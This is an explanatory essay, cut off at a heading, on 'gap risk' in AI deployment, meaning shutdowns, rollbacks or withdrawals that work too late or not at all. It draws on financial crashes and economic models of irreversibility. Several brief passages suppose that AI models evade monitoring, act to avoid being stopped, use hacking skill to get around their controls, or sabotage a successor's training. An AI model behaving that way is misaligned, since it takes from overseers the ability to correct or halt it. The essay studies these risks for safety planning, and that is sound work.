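# Gap risk in AI deployment: when a planned halt or rollback no longer works

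## What gap risk is and how AI safety plans rely on an exit

Gap risk is the risk that losses jump past the limit that a planned exit was supposed to set. The term comes from finance. Suppose an investor buys a share at 100 and leaves a stop order at 90, which is a standing instruction to sell once the price reaches that level. The investor expects to lose 10 at worst. Then the company announces bad news overnight, and the next trade is at 70. The stop order goes off, but the broker sells at 70, so the investor loses 30.

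The order worked as designed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin* on stop orders describes the stop price as a trigger for a sale at whatever the market then offers. When prices move fast, the price obtained "can deviate significantly from the stop price". A stop-limit order prevents a sale at a very low price by setting a minimum, say 85, but in a gap it can leave the investor with no exit. In the example nobody offers 85, so the order never fills, and the investor still owns the share at 70 and perhaps later at 50. Setting the stop closer to the current price makes it more likely that a brief dip during the day will trigger a sale well below the closing price.

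Gaps matter enough in finance that banks have designed contracts to pass the risk on to others. The famous cases are the crash of October 1987 and the Swiss franc's jump in January 2015. Tankov's *Pricing and hedging gap risk* showed that nobody can price these contracts with a model that leaves out jumps. If a price can only move smoothly, it must pass through 90 on its way from 100 to 70, and a stop order set at 90 always sells at 90. Gap risk in such a model is zero by assumption. People can easily make the same assumption about AI by supposing that a system going wrong will first pass through a stage that is bad enough to notice but still mild enough to stop.

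### From share prices to deployed models

Many AI safety plans accept some risk on the grounds that the developer can end the deployment if things go badly. An exit is any planned way of ending or reversing a deployment, such as a pause, shutdown, rollback, withdrawal or recall. A halt stops a system from acting further but doesn't undo what it has already done. A rollback restores an earlier version or state, and a recall gets back copies that other people already hold.

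A developer's options depend largely on who holds the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API), so the developer can change the service or cut it off. Other developers publish open weights, which anyone may download, run and modify, and the developer cannot change or shut off those copies. For this reason, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident response guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, limits its proposals to hosted models. It describes the same restrictions as "largely unenforceable" for open models.

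An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, rather than only answering like a chatbot. By the time someone stops an agent, it may have sent messages, changed files or started other programs, and the effects of those actions continue after it stops.

An AI company can face both of the investor's bad outcomes. If it shuts down a hosted model two days into a fraud campaign, it gets out, but with more harm done than it planned for. It cannot get out at all if it wants to withdraw weights after thousands of downloads. The comparison understates the AI developer's problem in one respect, because a stop order triggers automatically. The market publishes the price, and the investor chose the trigger in advance. No published number tracks a model's harmful behavior, and O'Brien and colleagues warned that advanced models might evade the monitoring meant to find it.

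### Time to stop, reach and residual harm

An exit has five stages. First, a person or an automatic monitor has to detect the problem. Second, someone with the authority has to decide to act. Third, staff or software have to carry out the decision. Fourth, the stop has to reach every running copy of the system and anything the system has started. Fifth, any damage has to be repaired.

The time to stop is the sum of detection time, decision time and execution time (the first three stages), counted from the start of the harmful behavior. Counting from the first alarm would understate it, because the harm starts before the alarm. Reach is the share of running copies and continuing effects that a stop acts on. Residual harm is the damage that remains after a stop has fully worked, which the repair stage can reduce but not eliminate.

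Let T be the time to stop, H the time until the harm is complete, and C the time until the exit closes, meaning that stopping no longer works. There is a gap if either H or C is less than T. O'Brien and colleagues gave an example of each. If a model writes out the design of a new pathogen, the potential harm is complete once the text reaches the user, so H is only seconds and only an automatic filter can act in time. If someone copies the weights out of the company, the exit closes for the stolen copy at that moment.

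One of their invented scenarios gives enough detail to estimate when the first halt would occur. A developer has released "Model D" with access to the internet. At 1 a.m. one copy, which a user has told to develop a universal antiviral, begins to hijack requests meant for other copies to gain computing power. In the first hour about 15% of requests get unrelated answers, and over the next hour the share rises to about 30%. Only about a tenth of these answers go to a person who can mark them as unsatisfactory; the rest go to other software. An automatic rule closes the service to all but a short list of essential customers once unsatisfactory responses pass 3%. A tenth of 15% is 1.5%, so on these figures the rule isn't triggered in the first hour. A tenth of 30% is 3%, which puts the first halt at about 3 a.m., assuming that every affected person complains.

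That halt does not cover the essential customers, who keep receiving hijacked answers. By 5 a.m., the security team has studied these answers and concluded that there was a hack. With the chief executive asleep, the team leader consults the company's playbook and orders a full shutdown without further authorization. Stopping therefore takes at least four hours, even though the company in this story has a security team on duty all night and a written plan that lets a junior person order the shutdown. Detection takes up about half of that time, and it is slow because most of the harm happens where no human is looking.

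### What developers plan to do

Shutdown is the bluntest tool a developer has. O'Brien and colleagues used the term "deployment corrections" for all the restrictions a developer can place on a model already in service, and sorted them into five kinds.

| Kind of correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocking particular people or groups; admitting only an approved list |
| Access frequency limits | Caps on prompts, on automated calls, on the number of users or of applications |
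| Capability or feature restrictions | Filters on outputs; shorter memory within a conversation; limits on users' retraining of the model or on its autonomy |
| Use case restrictions | Bans on high-stakes applications; narrower versions of the model; no access to outside tools |
| Shutdown | Removal from the market; cutting power to the servers; destroying the model; a ban on redeployment until independent reviewers approve |

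A developer can combine these and set some to trigger automatically where a human would be too slow. The first four disrupt users less than a shutdown because they leave the model running for some users or purposes, but this also means they restrict only part of its use. If the developer has misjudged where the harm comes from, a narrow correction will miss it, as the approved list did in the Model D story.

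O'Brien and colleagues also separated containment, which keeps an incident from spreading, from remediation, which fixes its cause. Suppose a user has obtained a pathogen design and circulated it widely. Containment has failed, and disabling the user's account will not retrieve the design. Remediation is still worth doing because it can prevent another incident. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) listed the feasibility of all five kinds as an open question and called for methods of shutting a model down without severely disrupting the services that depend on it.

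The companies' own plans are less specific. A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy for assessing and managing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since published their own, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Some developers have also promised to pause training under certain conditions, and some laws let authorities order a withdrawal or recall. In the frameworks themselves, the exit is mostly incident response.

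OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, refers to an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then judge whether the event qualifies as a safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams investigate the cause and scope and, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents". The company then works on longer-term fixes and reports to the authorities where the law requires it. The passage does not mention shutdown or rollback, or set a deadline for containment, though the internal plan may well do both. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) recorded that OpenAI's response activities include escalation thresholds, named response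 leads and on-call rotations. It found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind.

Elsewhere, OpenAI's framework does treat the loss of shutdown as a risk to be managed. It lists "loss of control" among its four categories of systemic risk, and defines it through the "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". For another of the four, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behavior, OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release may be more useful than testing before it. This approach relies on an exit, which is reasonable if large-scale manipulation builds up slowly enough for someone to see it and act.

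Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, applies similar reasoning to the theft of weights. It cites the "lower velocity of harm scenarios" as a reason against the costliest security for highly manipulative models. It recommends far stricter protection for a model that could fully automate AI research, because a thief with enough computing power might reach much more dangerous capabilities in a short time. The framework does not use the term "gap risk", but where H is short, Google focuses on preventing the theft.

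Google also builds in a margin by setting "alert thresholds" meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level of capability. It says it may test more often, or move the thresholds, if progress is fast enough to use up the margin. An investor who buys at 100, can bear a loss of 10 and fears a gap does much the same by placing the stop at 95 instead of 90. Google's commitments are looser after release, and the passage describing them gives no deadline. Its safeguards and risk assessments "may be updated" in light of incidents, and an internal body reviews material changes to a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough).

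Anthropic goes furthest in assuming that a detected problem can be fixed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its April version, recommends that developers show that their models will not commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. One way is to show that the models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, which, in the policy's bracketed words, "would generally mean unnoticed". This implies that people can usually undo the sabotage they notice. Inside an AI company that is often plausible. If staff find that a model has tampered with the training of its successor, they can discard the successor and start again from an earlier version. It is much less plausible for weights that have left the company or for an agent that has acted on other people's systems, where noticing is only the first of the five stages. Anthropic has since replaced that version,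 most recently with version 3.4 in July 2026, and describes its response to safety incidents in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

### Why a developer might hesitate

Deciding to withdraw a model takes longer when people are reluctant to do it. O'Brien and colleagues expected developers to hesitate, mainly because a withdrawal would hurt their business. Pulling a model breaks the products that other companies have built on it, which damages the developer's reputation. Revenue stops, and customers may move to a rival and stay there. If the service contracts do not allow for a sudden withdrawal, the developer may also face legal claims. A cautious company has no assurance that its competitors will hold back, and openly available models may soon match the capability it withdrew, leaving it with all of these losses and only a temporary benefit.

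Some of the reluctance is in the public interest, because switching off a model that supports emergency services or an energy network could itself lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues therefore wanted developers and their customers to agree on fallbacks in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators, and to include the right to withdraw in contracts. They also worried that competition gives companies a reason to play down risks before release, which makes safety depend more on corrections afterwards. Companies may then take less care before release if they believe they can reliably withdraw a model later.

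In two early cases, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for science that invented facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues did not find these cases very reassuring because neither model had been available long enough for other products to depend on it. They feared that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as the models spread through the economy.

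The British scholar of technology policy David Collingridge had described this pattern in general terms in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that technology is difficult to control because in its early stages, when control is possible, people cannot know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". One of his examples was an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which took the car's most serious problem to be the dust it raised from untarred roads. People could see the dust and deal with it, but the car's larger effects became clear only after towns and working lives had grown up around it.

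Collingridge's dilemma suggests that a gap can open slowly, as well as in the sudden way traders fear. An exit can close over months as users come to rely on a system, before anyone has the evidence to justify removing it, and the situation may never look like an emergency. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this problem. He advised decision-makers to keep the ability to change a technology even after it has spread.

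## Stop orders that failed: the 1987 crash and the Swiss franc in 2015

Financial markets have the best records of sudden gaps, because exchanges log the time and price of each trade. Many large funds were relying on a selling strategy called portfolio insurance when US stocks crashed on 19 October 1987, and currency traders were relying on stop orders when the Swiss franc jumped on 15 January 2015. Both groups had planned their exits and automated much of the process, but had trouble finding anyone to trade with.

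### How portfolio insurance works

Portfolio insurance is a trading rule, despite its name. A fund chooses a floor, the lowest value it is willing to accept for its portfolio, and sells stocks gradually as prices fall. If it sells fast enough, it holds only bonds or cash when the portfolio reaches the floor, so further falls in stock prices cause no more losses. When prices rise, it buys stocks again and gets some of the gains.

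The constant-proportion version of the rule is the easiest to work through. Let V be the value of the portfolio and F the floor, so that V − F is the cushion between them. The fund keeps this amount in stocks and the rest in bonds:

exposure = m × (V − F)

The multiplier m is a fixed number greater than 1. If a portfolio is worth 100, with a floor of 80 and a multiplier of 5, the cushion is 20 and the exposure is 100, so the fund starts entirely in stocks. Suppose stock prices then fall by 10% three times, and the fund trades after each fall (leaving out interest and trading costs).

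| | Portfolio value | Cushion | Stocks held after trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| After the first 10% fall | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| After the second | 85 | 5 | 25 |
| After the third | 82.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

Stocks have lost 27.1% in total, but the fund is still above its floor. Each fall halves the cushion without using it up.

A single jump is different. If stocks lose a fraction x of their price before the fund can trade, the fund loses x × m × (V − F), which leaves a cushion of

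(V − F) × (1 − m × x)

This is negative whenever x is larger than 1/m. With a multiplier of 5, the fund can therefore survive any single drop of up to 20%. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 22.6% on 19 October 1987. If the index had fallen that far in one jump, the fund would have dropped from 100 to 77.4, which is 2.6 below the floor, even though the fund survived a larger total fall in the table.

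The real fall in 1987 took a whole trading day. Most portfolio insurers at the time used option theory to work out how much stock to hold, and the constant-proportion rule is a variation that doesn't use options, as Jessen explains in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance*. Both methods require the fund to sell as prices fall. A fund that could have kept selling all day at the quoted prices should have come through the crash fairly well.

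### How the insurers ran short of buyers

*A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) explains why the funds could not do that. The Federal Reserve paper draws heavily on the Brady report, the findings of a presidential task force on the crash. Because rerunning their computer models took time and each trade cost money, insurers ran the models periodically and traded in batches instead of continuously. They also preferred to sell stock index futures (contracts whose value follows a stock index) rather than the stocks themselves, because futures were cheaper to trade and many insurers had no authority to sell their clients' shares. Their exit therefore depended on finding buyers for the futures. A week before the crash, the *Wall Street Journal* reported concerns that in a falling market the strategy "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

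By the close on Friday 16 October, the S&P 500 had dropped more than 9% in a week. The insurers had sold less than their models required, so they had a backlog of sales for Monday. Other institutions could guess this, and some decided to sell first.

On Monday morning, sell orders outnumbered buy orders so heavily that many of the New York exchange's specialists, the members responsible for keeping a market going in particular stocks, did not open trading in their stocks for the first hour. At 10 a.m., stocks making up 30% of the S&P 500's value were still not trading. The futures market opened on time, and prices there fell quickly. When the stocks finally opened far below Friday's prices, the insurers followed their models and sold more, now in stocks as well as futures. Many specialists bought heavily early in the day, but their growing losses left them without the money to continue. Trade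 confirmations arrived more than an hour late, so investors did not know whether their orders had gone through. S&P 500 futures ended the day down 29%, against about 20% for the index itself, so anyone who got out through futures near the close got a much worse price than the index implied.

Portfolio insurers made about 40% of that day's futures sales, excluding those by professional market makers. Each fund assumed that someone would buy what it sold. This was reasonable for one fund, but many funds had similar rules, so the same fall in prices led them all to try to sell to the same buyers at once. Each sale also pushed prices lower, which triggered more sales under the other funds' rules.

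Accounts differ on how much of the crash this explains. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, described the "Cascade Theory" as perhaps the most widely held view. In this theory, the insurers' selling and other computerized trading turned a moderate decline into a crash. According to Carlson, the SEC gave the theory some support, arguing that other investors could not tell how much more the insurers had to sell, which may have discouraged them from buying. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, concluded that portfolio insurance contributed significantly to the selling but could not alone account for the size of the crash. The acting head of the federal futures regulator thought that the trading records did not fit a cascade at all. Insurers were not the only sellers, but whatever started the fall, they were trying to sell more than the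 market could absorb.

AI customers could run into the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues wanted them to arrange fallbacks in case a developer withdraws a model. If thousands of companies choose the same rival service as their fallback, that service may not have enough computing power to take them all at once.

The crash also gives some evidence on trading halts. Shortly after 1 p.m. on Monday, news spread that the SEC's chairman was open to a "very temporary" halt. Traders reportedly sold faster because they feared that a closed market would lock them into their positions. Around midday on Tuesday, the Chicago exchanges suspended trading in many stock-index options and futures. Stocks in New York began to recover, but they fell again when futures reopened about an hour later, so the suspension seems to have helped while it lasted.

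### The chance of a jump

*Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance in presence of Jumps in Asset Prices* (Cont and Tankov, 2007) begins with a model without jumps, in which a fund that trades continuously never falls below its floor, whatever its multiplier m. The model absurdly implies that, as long as stocks have a higher expected return than bonds, a manager can increase the fund's expected return without limit, and at no risk to the floor, by raising m.

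Cont and Tankov then added jumps that arrive at random. Let λ be the average number of jumps per year that are large enough to break the floor, meaning that they take away at least 1/m of the stock's price. The probability that the fund breaks its floor within T years is

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

This formula leaves out ordinary price movements because the fund can trade while they happen. Raising m raises λ because a smaller jump is then enough to break the floor. Using ten years of daily prices, Cont and Tankov estimated that a fund holding Microsoft shares would have a 5% chance of breaking its floor over five years at a multiplier of about 5.5, and a fund holding General Motors shares at about 6. A 5% chance over five years is roughly one such jump per century, so a manager could easily spend a career without seeing one and conclude that the exit works.

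They also calculated how much a fund loses when the floor breaks. The two funds had similar chances of a break, but the Microsoft fund's expected loss was far larger. Microsoft's shares had the higher expected return, so by the time a jump came, the cushion would probably have grown and the rule would have put more money into stocks. Similarly, a deployed AI model that works well for a year can gain users and permissions, so a sudden failure then does more harm than it would have at launch.

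Cont and Tankov had little confidence in their own estimates of how often jumps occur. The share prices they used contained relatively few large jumps. They suggested that managers choose more severe figures and treat the calculation as a stress test.

### The Swiss franc, 15 January 2015

In September 2011 the Swiss National Bank set a minimum exchange rate of 1.20 francs per euro, because it thought an overvalued franc threatened the Swiss economy. It promised to defend the rate by buying foreign currency in "unlimited quantities". Anyone holding euros against francs seemed assured of a buyer at 1.20, and some traders also placed stop orders around that level. Euromoney's *Capital controls anyone?* reported that in an early test the rate slipped to 1.1998 within seconds and promptly recovered to about 1.2010. A trader who judged the risk from that episode would have expected to lose almost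 nothing if the rate fell below 1.20.

By January 2015 the euro was weakening steadily. In *SNB monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate*, Jordan (2015), the chairman of the Swiss National Bank, told shareholders that only permanent purchases "of rapidly increasing magnitude" could have held the minimum rate of 1.20 francs per euro. Hedgeweek's *Absorbing currency market liquidity shocks* reports that a week before the bank dropped the minimum, he had said it saw no reason to do so. The bank could hardly have given notice, since traders would have rushed to sell it their euros at 1.20 before the minimum ended.

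The Swiss National Bank announced its decision at 9:30 a.m. UK time. *Gauging market dynamics using trade repository data*, a Bank of England study by Cielinska, Joseph and colleagues (2017), traced the market's reaction.

| UK time | Francs per euro | Rise in the franc |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | Just above 1.20 | – |
| 9:32 | About 1.08 | 11% |
| 9:37 | About 1.01 | 19% |
| 9:49 | 0.85 | 41% |
| 10:10 | About 1.05 | 15% |

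The rate first dropped below 1.20 after 47 seconds. At the low of 0.85, someone holding euros had lost 29% in francs.

With stop orders in place, detection and decision took almost no time, and the delay was in execution. Cielinska and colleagues counted 268 trades in euro-franc forwards (agreements to exchange the currencies at a later date) in the first five minutes, nearly 60 times the usual number, but most were small. Only three large dealer banks appeared to be trading much with customers during the first 20 minutes. Hedgeweek reported that EBS, a major electronic trading platform, had both buying and selling prices available for only 56% of the first 15 minutes.

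Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2018) separated the trades that people entered by hand on EBS from those made by computer programs. That day, the programs of hedge funds and trading firms took up more offers than they supplied, while people trading by hand supplied more than they took up. Breedon and colleagues suspected that the programs had reacted too similarly, which recalls the insurers of 1987.

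The retail currency broker FXCM filled 18% of its clients' euro-franc orders at 1.17 or better and the rest somewhere above 1.00 once buyers returned, according to Finance Magnates' *FXCM February Volumes Dive 41% as Post SNB Clouds Persist*. A client with a stop at 1.19 might have sold at little more than 1.00. FXCM argued that its circuit breakers had protected its clients from the even lower prices that customers of some other brokers got.

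Borrowing made these losses much worse. FXCM's chief executive, Drew Niv, told Finance Magnates that more than 3,000 clients had held slightly over $1 billion in euro-franc positions, backed by about $80 million of collateral. The positions were about 12.5 times the collateral, so by the same 1/m result, a move of 1/12.5, or 8%, was enough to wipe the collateral out. The euro fell by about 10% within two minutes, after which clients could owe the broker money. In its first statement that day, FXCM estimated these debts at $225 million and warned that it might be in breach of capital requirements. The next day it arranged $300 million of financing from another company, Leucadia. FXCM (2015) eventually put the debts at about $276 million.

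*News for customers of Alpari (UK) Limited*, a notice from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, records that Alpari UK judged itself no longer solvent and entered special administration on 19 January. Alpari had more than 100,000 customers. The regulator's initial view was that the money the broker held for them was all there, but Finance Magnates' *Alpari UK Final Client Money Distribution Totals $0.82 on the Dollar* later reported that they got back about 82 cents on the dollar. The gap in the franc's price may therefore have caused losses for customers who had never traded the franc.

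### What traders do about gaps

The simplest protection is a smaller position. If the fund in the example had used a multiplier of 4, it would have held 80 in stocks, and a sudden 22.6% fall would have left it with 81.9, still above the floor. A smaller position also gains less whenever stocks rise.

A trader can also buy a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price however far the market has fallen. IBKR Campus, the educational site of the broker Interactive Brokers, gives the example of a share trading at $28.50. A stop order at $28 costs nothing to place but offers little protection against an overnight gap. A put option at $28 gains value as the share falls and can offset the loss. But the trader has to pay for the option, and it loses value over time even if nothing goes wrong.

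Some brokers sell guaranteed stops. For a premium, the broker promises the stop price even if the market jumps past it, and covers the difference. A large enough gap can leave the broker unable to pay. Fund managers have also passed on their gap risk. Cont and Tankov describe "crash notes", whose buyers typically earned about one percentage point a year above a benchmark interest rate but lost part of their money if the fund's underlying portfolio suddenly dropped by more than, say, 5%.

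### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Of these remedies, taking a smaller position applies best to AI. A developer can release a model to fewer users, or give an agent fewer permissions, to limit the harm done before anyone reacts. Options and guaranteed stops work because the loss is financial and someone will accept a fee to bear it. An insurer could compensate the victims of an AI-assisted fraud, but no payment can retrieve a pathogen design. Also, no one has ten years of daily data to estimate how often AI systems fail suddenly.

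An AI agent might also act to avoid being stopped. A stock price can't do that, though other traders may try to get ahead of a stop order, as some did in 1987 when they sold before the portfolio insurers.

The developer of a hosted model can switch off the servers it owns or rents without finding a buyer, as a trader must to exit a position. Execution, the stage that failed in both crashes, can therefore be quick. The developer's delays are more likely to come in detection and decision.

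The comparison is weakest when a deployment cannot be reversed at all. Even at 9:49 on the morning of the franc's jump, a trader could sell euros at 0.85 francs. The price was terrible, but the sale ended the position and prevented further losses. A developer that has released open weights cannot undo the release, even by accepting a larger loss.

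## What an exit is worth: a calculation and two economic models

Economists studying environmental damage in the 1970s identified a disadvantage of irreversible choices that ordinary cost-benefit calculations leave out. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that would permanently destroy public forests. Planners who wait may learn more about what the forests are worth and can still build the road later. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, similarly concluded that uncertainty about environmental costs will often justify some restriction of the activity that causes them.

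### The value of waiting

The same reasoning applies to the release of an AI system. Suppose a deployment yields benefits of 10 in each of two periods. With probability 0.2 the system is harmful, in which case it costs 60 in the second period instead of yielding 10. Suppose also that nobody can withdraw it. Releasing it now is worth

10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6

on average. Never releasing it is worth 0, and releasing it in the second period with no new information is worth 8 − 12 = −4, so a calculation based on averages favors releasing now. But suppose that a period of testing would show whether the system is harmful. A developer who waits gives up the first 10 and then releases the system only if it is harmless, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is therefore the better choice.

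The calculation based on averages left out the option value, which is the gain from being able to choose after learning:

option value = E[max(release, hold back)] − max(E[release], E[hold back])

Here E is the expected value, and all the terms refer to the second period. The first term is 8, because the developer learns first and then picks the better action. The second is 0, because a developer who has learned nothing does best to hold back. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that this value is never negative and does not depend on a dislike of risk. He also shows that it is mathematically the same as the value of being able to postpone a business investment, which works like an option to buy a share.

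According to the OECD, waiting has option value only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. A reliable exit removes the irreversibility, and so removes this reason to wait. The case for waiting is also clearest for all-or-nothing choices. Waiting is not always better when deciding how much to build, if benefits do not rise in proportion to the amount built.

### How reliable an exit has to be

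Now let the harm be 100, and give the developer an exit that works with probability q. Assume for the moment that everyone finds out at the start of the second period whether the system is harmful, even if nobody has used it. If the exit works, the second period brings neither benefit nor harm. Deploying now is then worth

10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 × (1 − q) = 18 − 20(1 − q)

Waiting is still worth 8, so deploying is better if q is above 0.5. If the harm is 400, deploying is worth 18 − 80(1 − q), and q has to be above 0.875. In general, for a benefit b per period, a probability p of harm and a harm of size D, deploying now is better if

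q > 1 − b/(pD)

The tolerable failure rate, b/(pD), shrinks as the harm D grows, much as the largest price drop a portfolio insurer can survive shrinks as its multiplier rises. With a harm of 10,000, the exit has to work 99.5% of the time. A developer would need about 600 successful drills in a row to be 95% confident of that figure, even if drills perfectly predicted how the exit would perform in a real emergency. If the developer has published the model's weights, the probability that the exit works, q, is close to 0.

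An exit is worth the amount by which it improves on the developer's next best choice. A perfect exit raises the value of deploying now to 18, compared with 8 for waiting, so it is worth 10. If the harm is 400, an exit with q = 0.99 makes deploying worth 17.2, so the exit is worth 9.2. With q = 0.6, deploying is worth −14, and the developer should wait. Raising q from 0.6 to 0.85 adds nothing, because deploying would then be worth 6 and waiting would still be better.

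A late exit can be as bad as an unreliable one. Suppose the exit works 99% of the time, but takes effect only after a fifth of the harm of 400 has happened. The expected harm is then 80 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2), or about 16.6, so deploying is worth only about 1.4. For deployment to beat waiting at this level of harm, the exit must prevent at least seven-eighths of the expected harm. An exit that fails completely one time in eight prevents that share, and so does one that always works but only after an eighth of the harm is done.

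### Wrong-way risk

In these formulas, q is the probability that the exit works when the system is harmful. Most drills take place when nothing is wrong, so they don't measure q. Suppose an exit always works on harmless systems but on only 60% of harmful ones. Since 80% of systems are harmless, it works 92% of the time overall. That is above the threshold of 0.875, and using 0.92 as q in the formula for a harm of 400 gives deployment a value of 11.6. The correct q is 0.6, which gives a value of −14.

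A related problem in finance is wrong-way risk, which is exposure that grows just when the protection against it weakens. The EU's bank capital rules, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 291 Wrong-Way Risk*, distinguish two forms. The risk is general when a bank's trading partners become more likely to default because of broad market conditions. It is specific when the nature of a transaction means that a particular partner owes the bank more just as that partner becomes more likely to default.

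Banks learned about this at great expense in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Many had bought protection on securities backed by US mortgages from specialist insurers known as monolines. When the securities lost value, the banks needed the insurance, but the same losses reduced the insurers' capital and cast doubt on their credit ratings, which were often the highest available (European Central Bank, *"Monoline" financial guarantors*, 2008). ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, examined the filings of 12 banking companies from 2007 to 2010 and counted about $54 billion in write-downs, according to A-Team Insight's *Monoline Exposures Resulted in $54 Billion in Charges for Banks*. A bank that judged its insurer by how promptly it paid small claims in good years would have learned little about whether it could pay in 2008.

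An AI developer can face wrong-way risk for several reasons. The hacking skill that makes an agent dangerous may also help it get around the controls meant to stop it. A monitor that is a copy of the same model may have the same faults. A model may also do the most damage where it has the most users, which is where switching it off is hardest. A developer would get a better estimate of q from drills in which testers play a system that is trying to keep running, though the testers might be less skilled than the real system.

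### The case for gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied option value to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that grows faster. If the new technology turns out to be dangerous, a disaster strikes at a random time and damages every sector using it, in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Only some sectors can switch back to the old technology. One of their examples of a sector that can't is schools, which might find it impossible to give up language models even after seeing that the models harm learning.

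Time without a disaster makes society more confident. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability that the technology is dangerous and assume that, if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 13% after ten quiet years, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40. A planner acting for society should let a sector adopt once

extra output now > μ × λ × η × discounted loss if the sector is stuck

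Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is. The third term, η, is the probability that the sector cannot switch back, or 1 − q. If the sector can always switch back, η is 0 and the planner adopts the new technology as soon as it produces more than the old one.

Adoption should be gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they would suffer, with the safest sectors going first and the others following as confidence grows. In the model's numerical example, half of all sectors cannot switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, the safest sectors should adopt it after about 18 years and the most dangerous after about 43. If nine in ten sectors could switch back, all sectors should adopt it within about 22 years,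 which is about two decades earlier for the most dangerous ones.

Their most surprising result is that a faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption. If growth is 3.8% instead of 2.6%, the safest sectors should adopt after about nine years, and full adoption should take almost 60. Faster growth makes the potential damage grow faster. It also means that a short delay loses only a small part of the benefits, because most of them lie far in the future.

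In this model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sector-specific taxes could correct this, but a regulator would need detailed knowledge of the harms. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let firms in other sectors choose freely.

The exact dates deserve little weight because the inputs are so uncertain, as Acemoglu and Lensman stress. They also hold η constant within each sector, but if longer use makes it harder to switch back, as Collingridge feared, the exit worsens while society is still learning. The most disputed assumption is that the disaster, and so the information, arrives at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology.

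### If only use reveals the harm

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this assumption "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance that a regulator finds out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so the regulator learns nothing if there is no adoption.

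Suppose AI yields benefits of 10 per period, but there is a 30% chance that it also causes damage of 40 per period. The expected damage is 12, more than the benefit, so a regulator who could never learn more would reject it. If adoption is reversible, full adoption now loses 2 on average in the first period but reveals whether the technology is harmful. In the second period the regulator keeps it only if it is harmless, for an expected gain of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The expected total is 7 − 2 = 5, so the regulator should adopt it.

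Gans compares the best first-period adoption rate with the best rate if no learning were possible. Given current information, an optimistic regulator expects benefits to exceed damage, and a pessimistic one expects the reverse.

| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for an optimist; faster for a moderate pessimist |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

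In the earlier example, Gans's assumption means that a developer who waits knows no more in the second period than in the first. Releasing a system that might cause a loss of 100 is then worth 8 − 20 = −12, because there has been no earlier use to reveal a warning that would trigger the exit. The developer does better never to release it, so waiting is worth 0 instead of 8. Deploying now is still worth 18 − 20(1 − q), which is positive if q is above 0.1.

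| Harm | q needed if waiting reveals the danger | q needed if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 400 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.991 |

If the harm is moderate, the decision to deploy can depend on whether the developer adopts Gans's assumption about how people learn or Acemoglu and Lensman's. With a harm of 100 and a q of 0.3, deploying is worth 4, so the developer should deploy under Gans's assumption and wait under Acemoglu and Lensman's. If the harm is very large, the two thresholds are almost equal, and the quality of the exit matters far more than how people learn.

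### Which assumption fits a deployment

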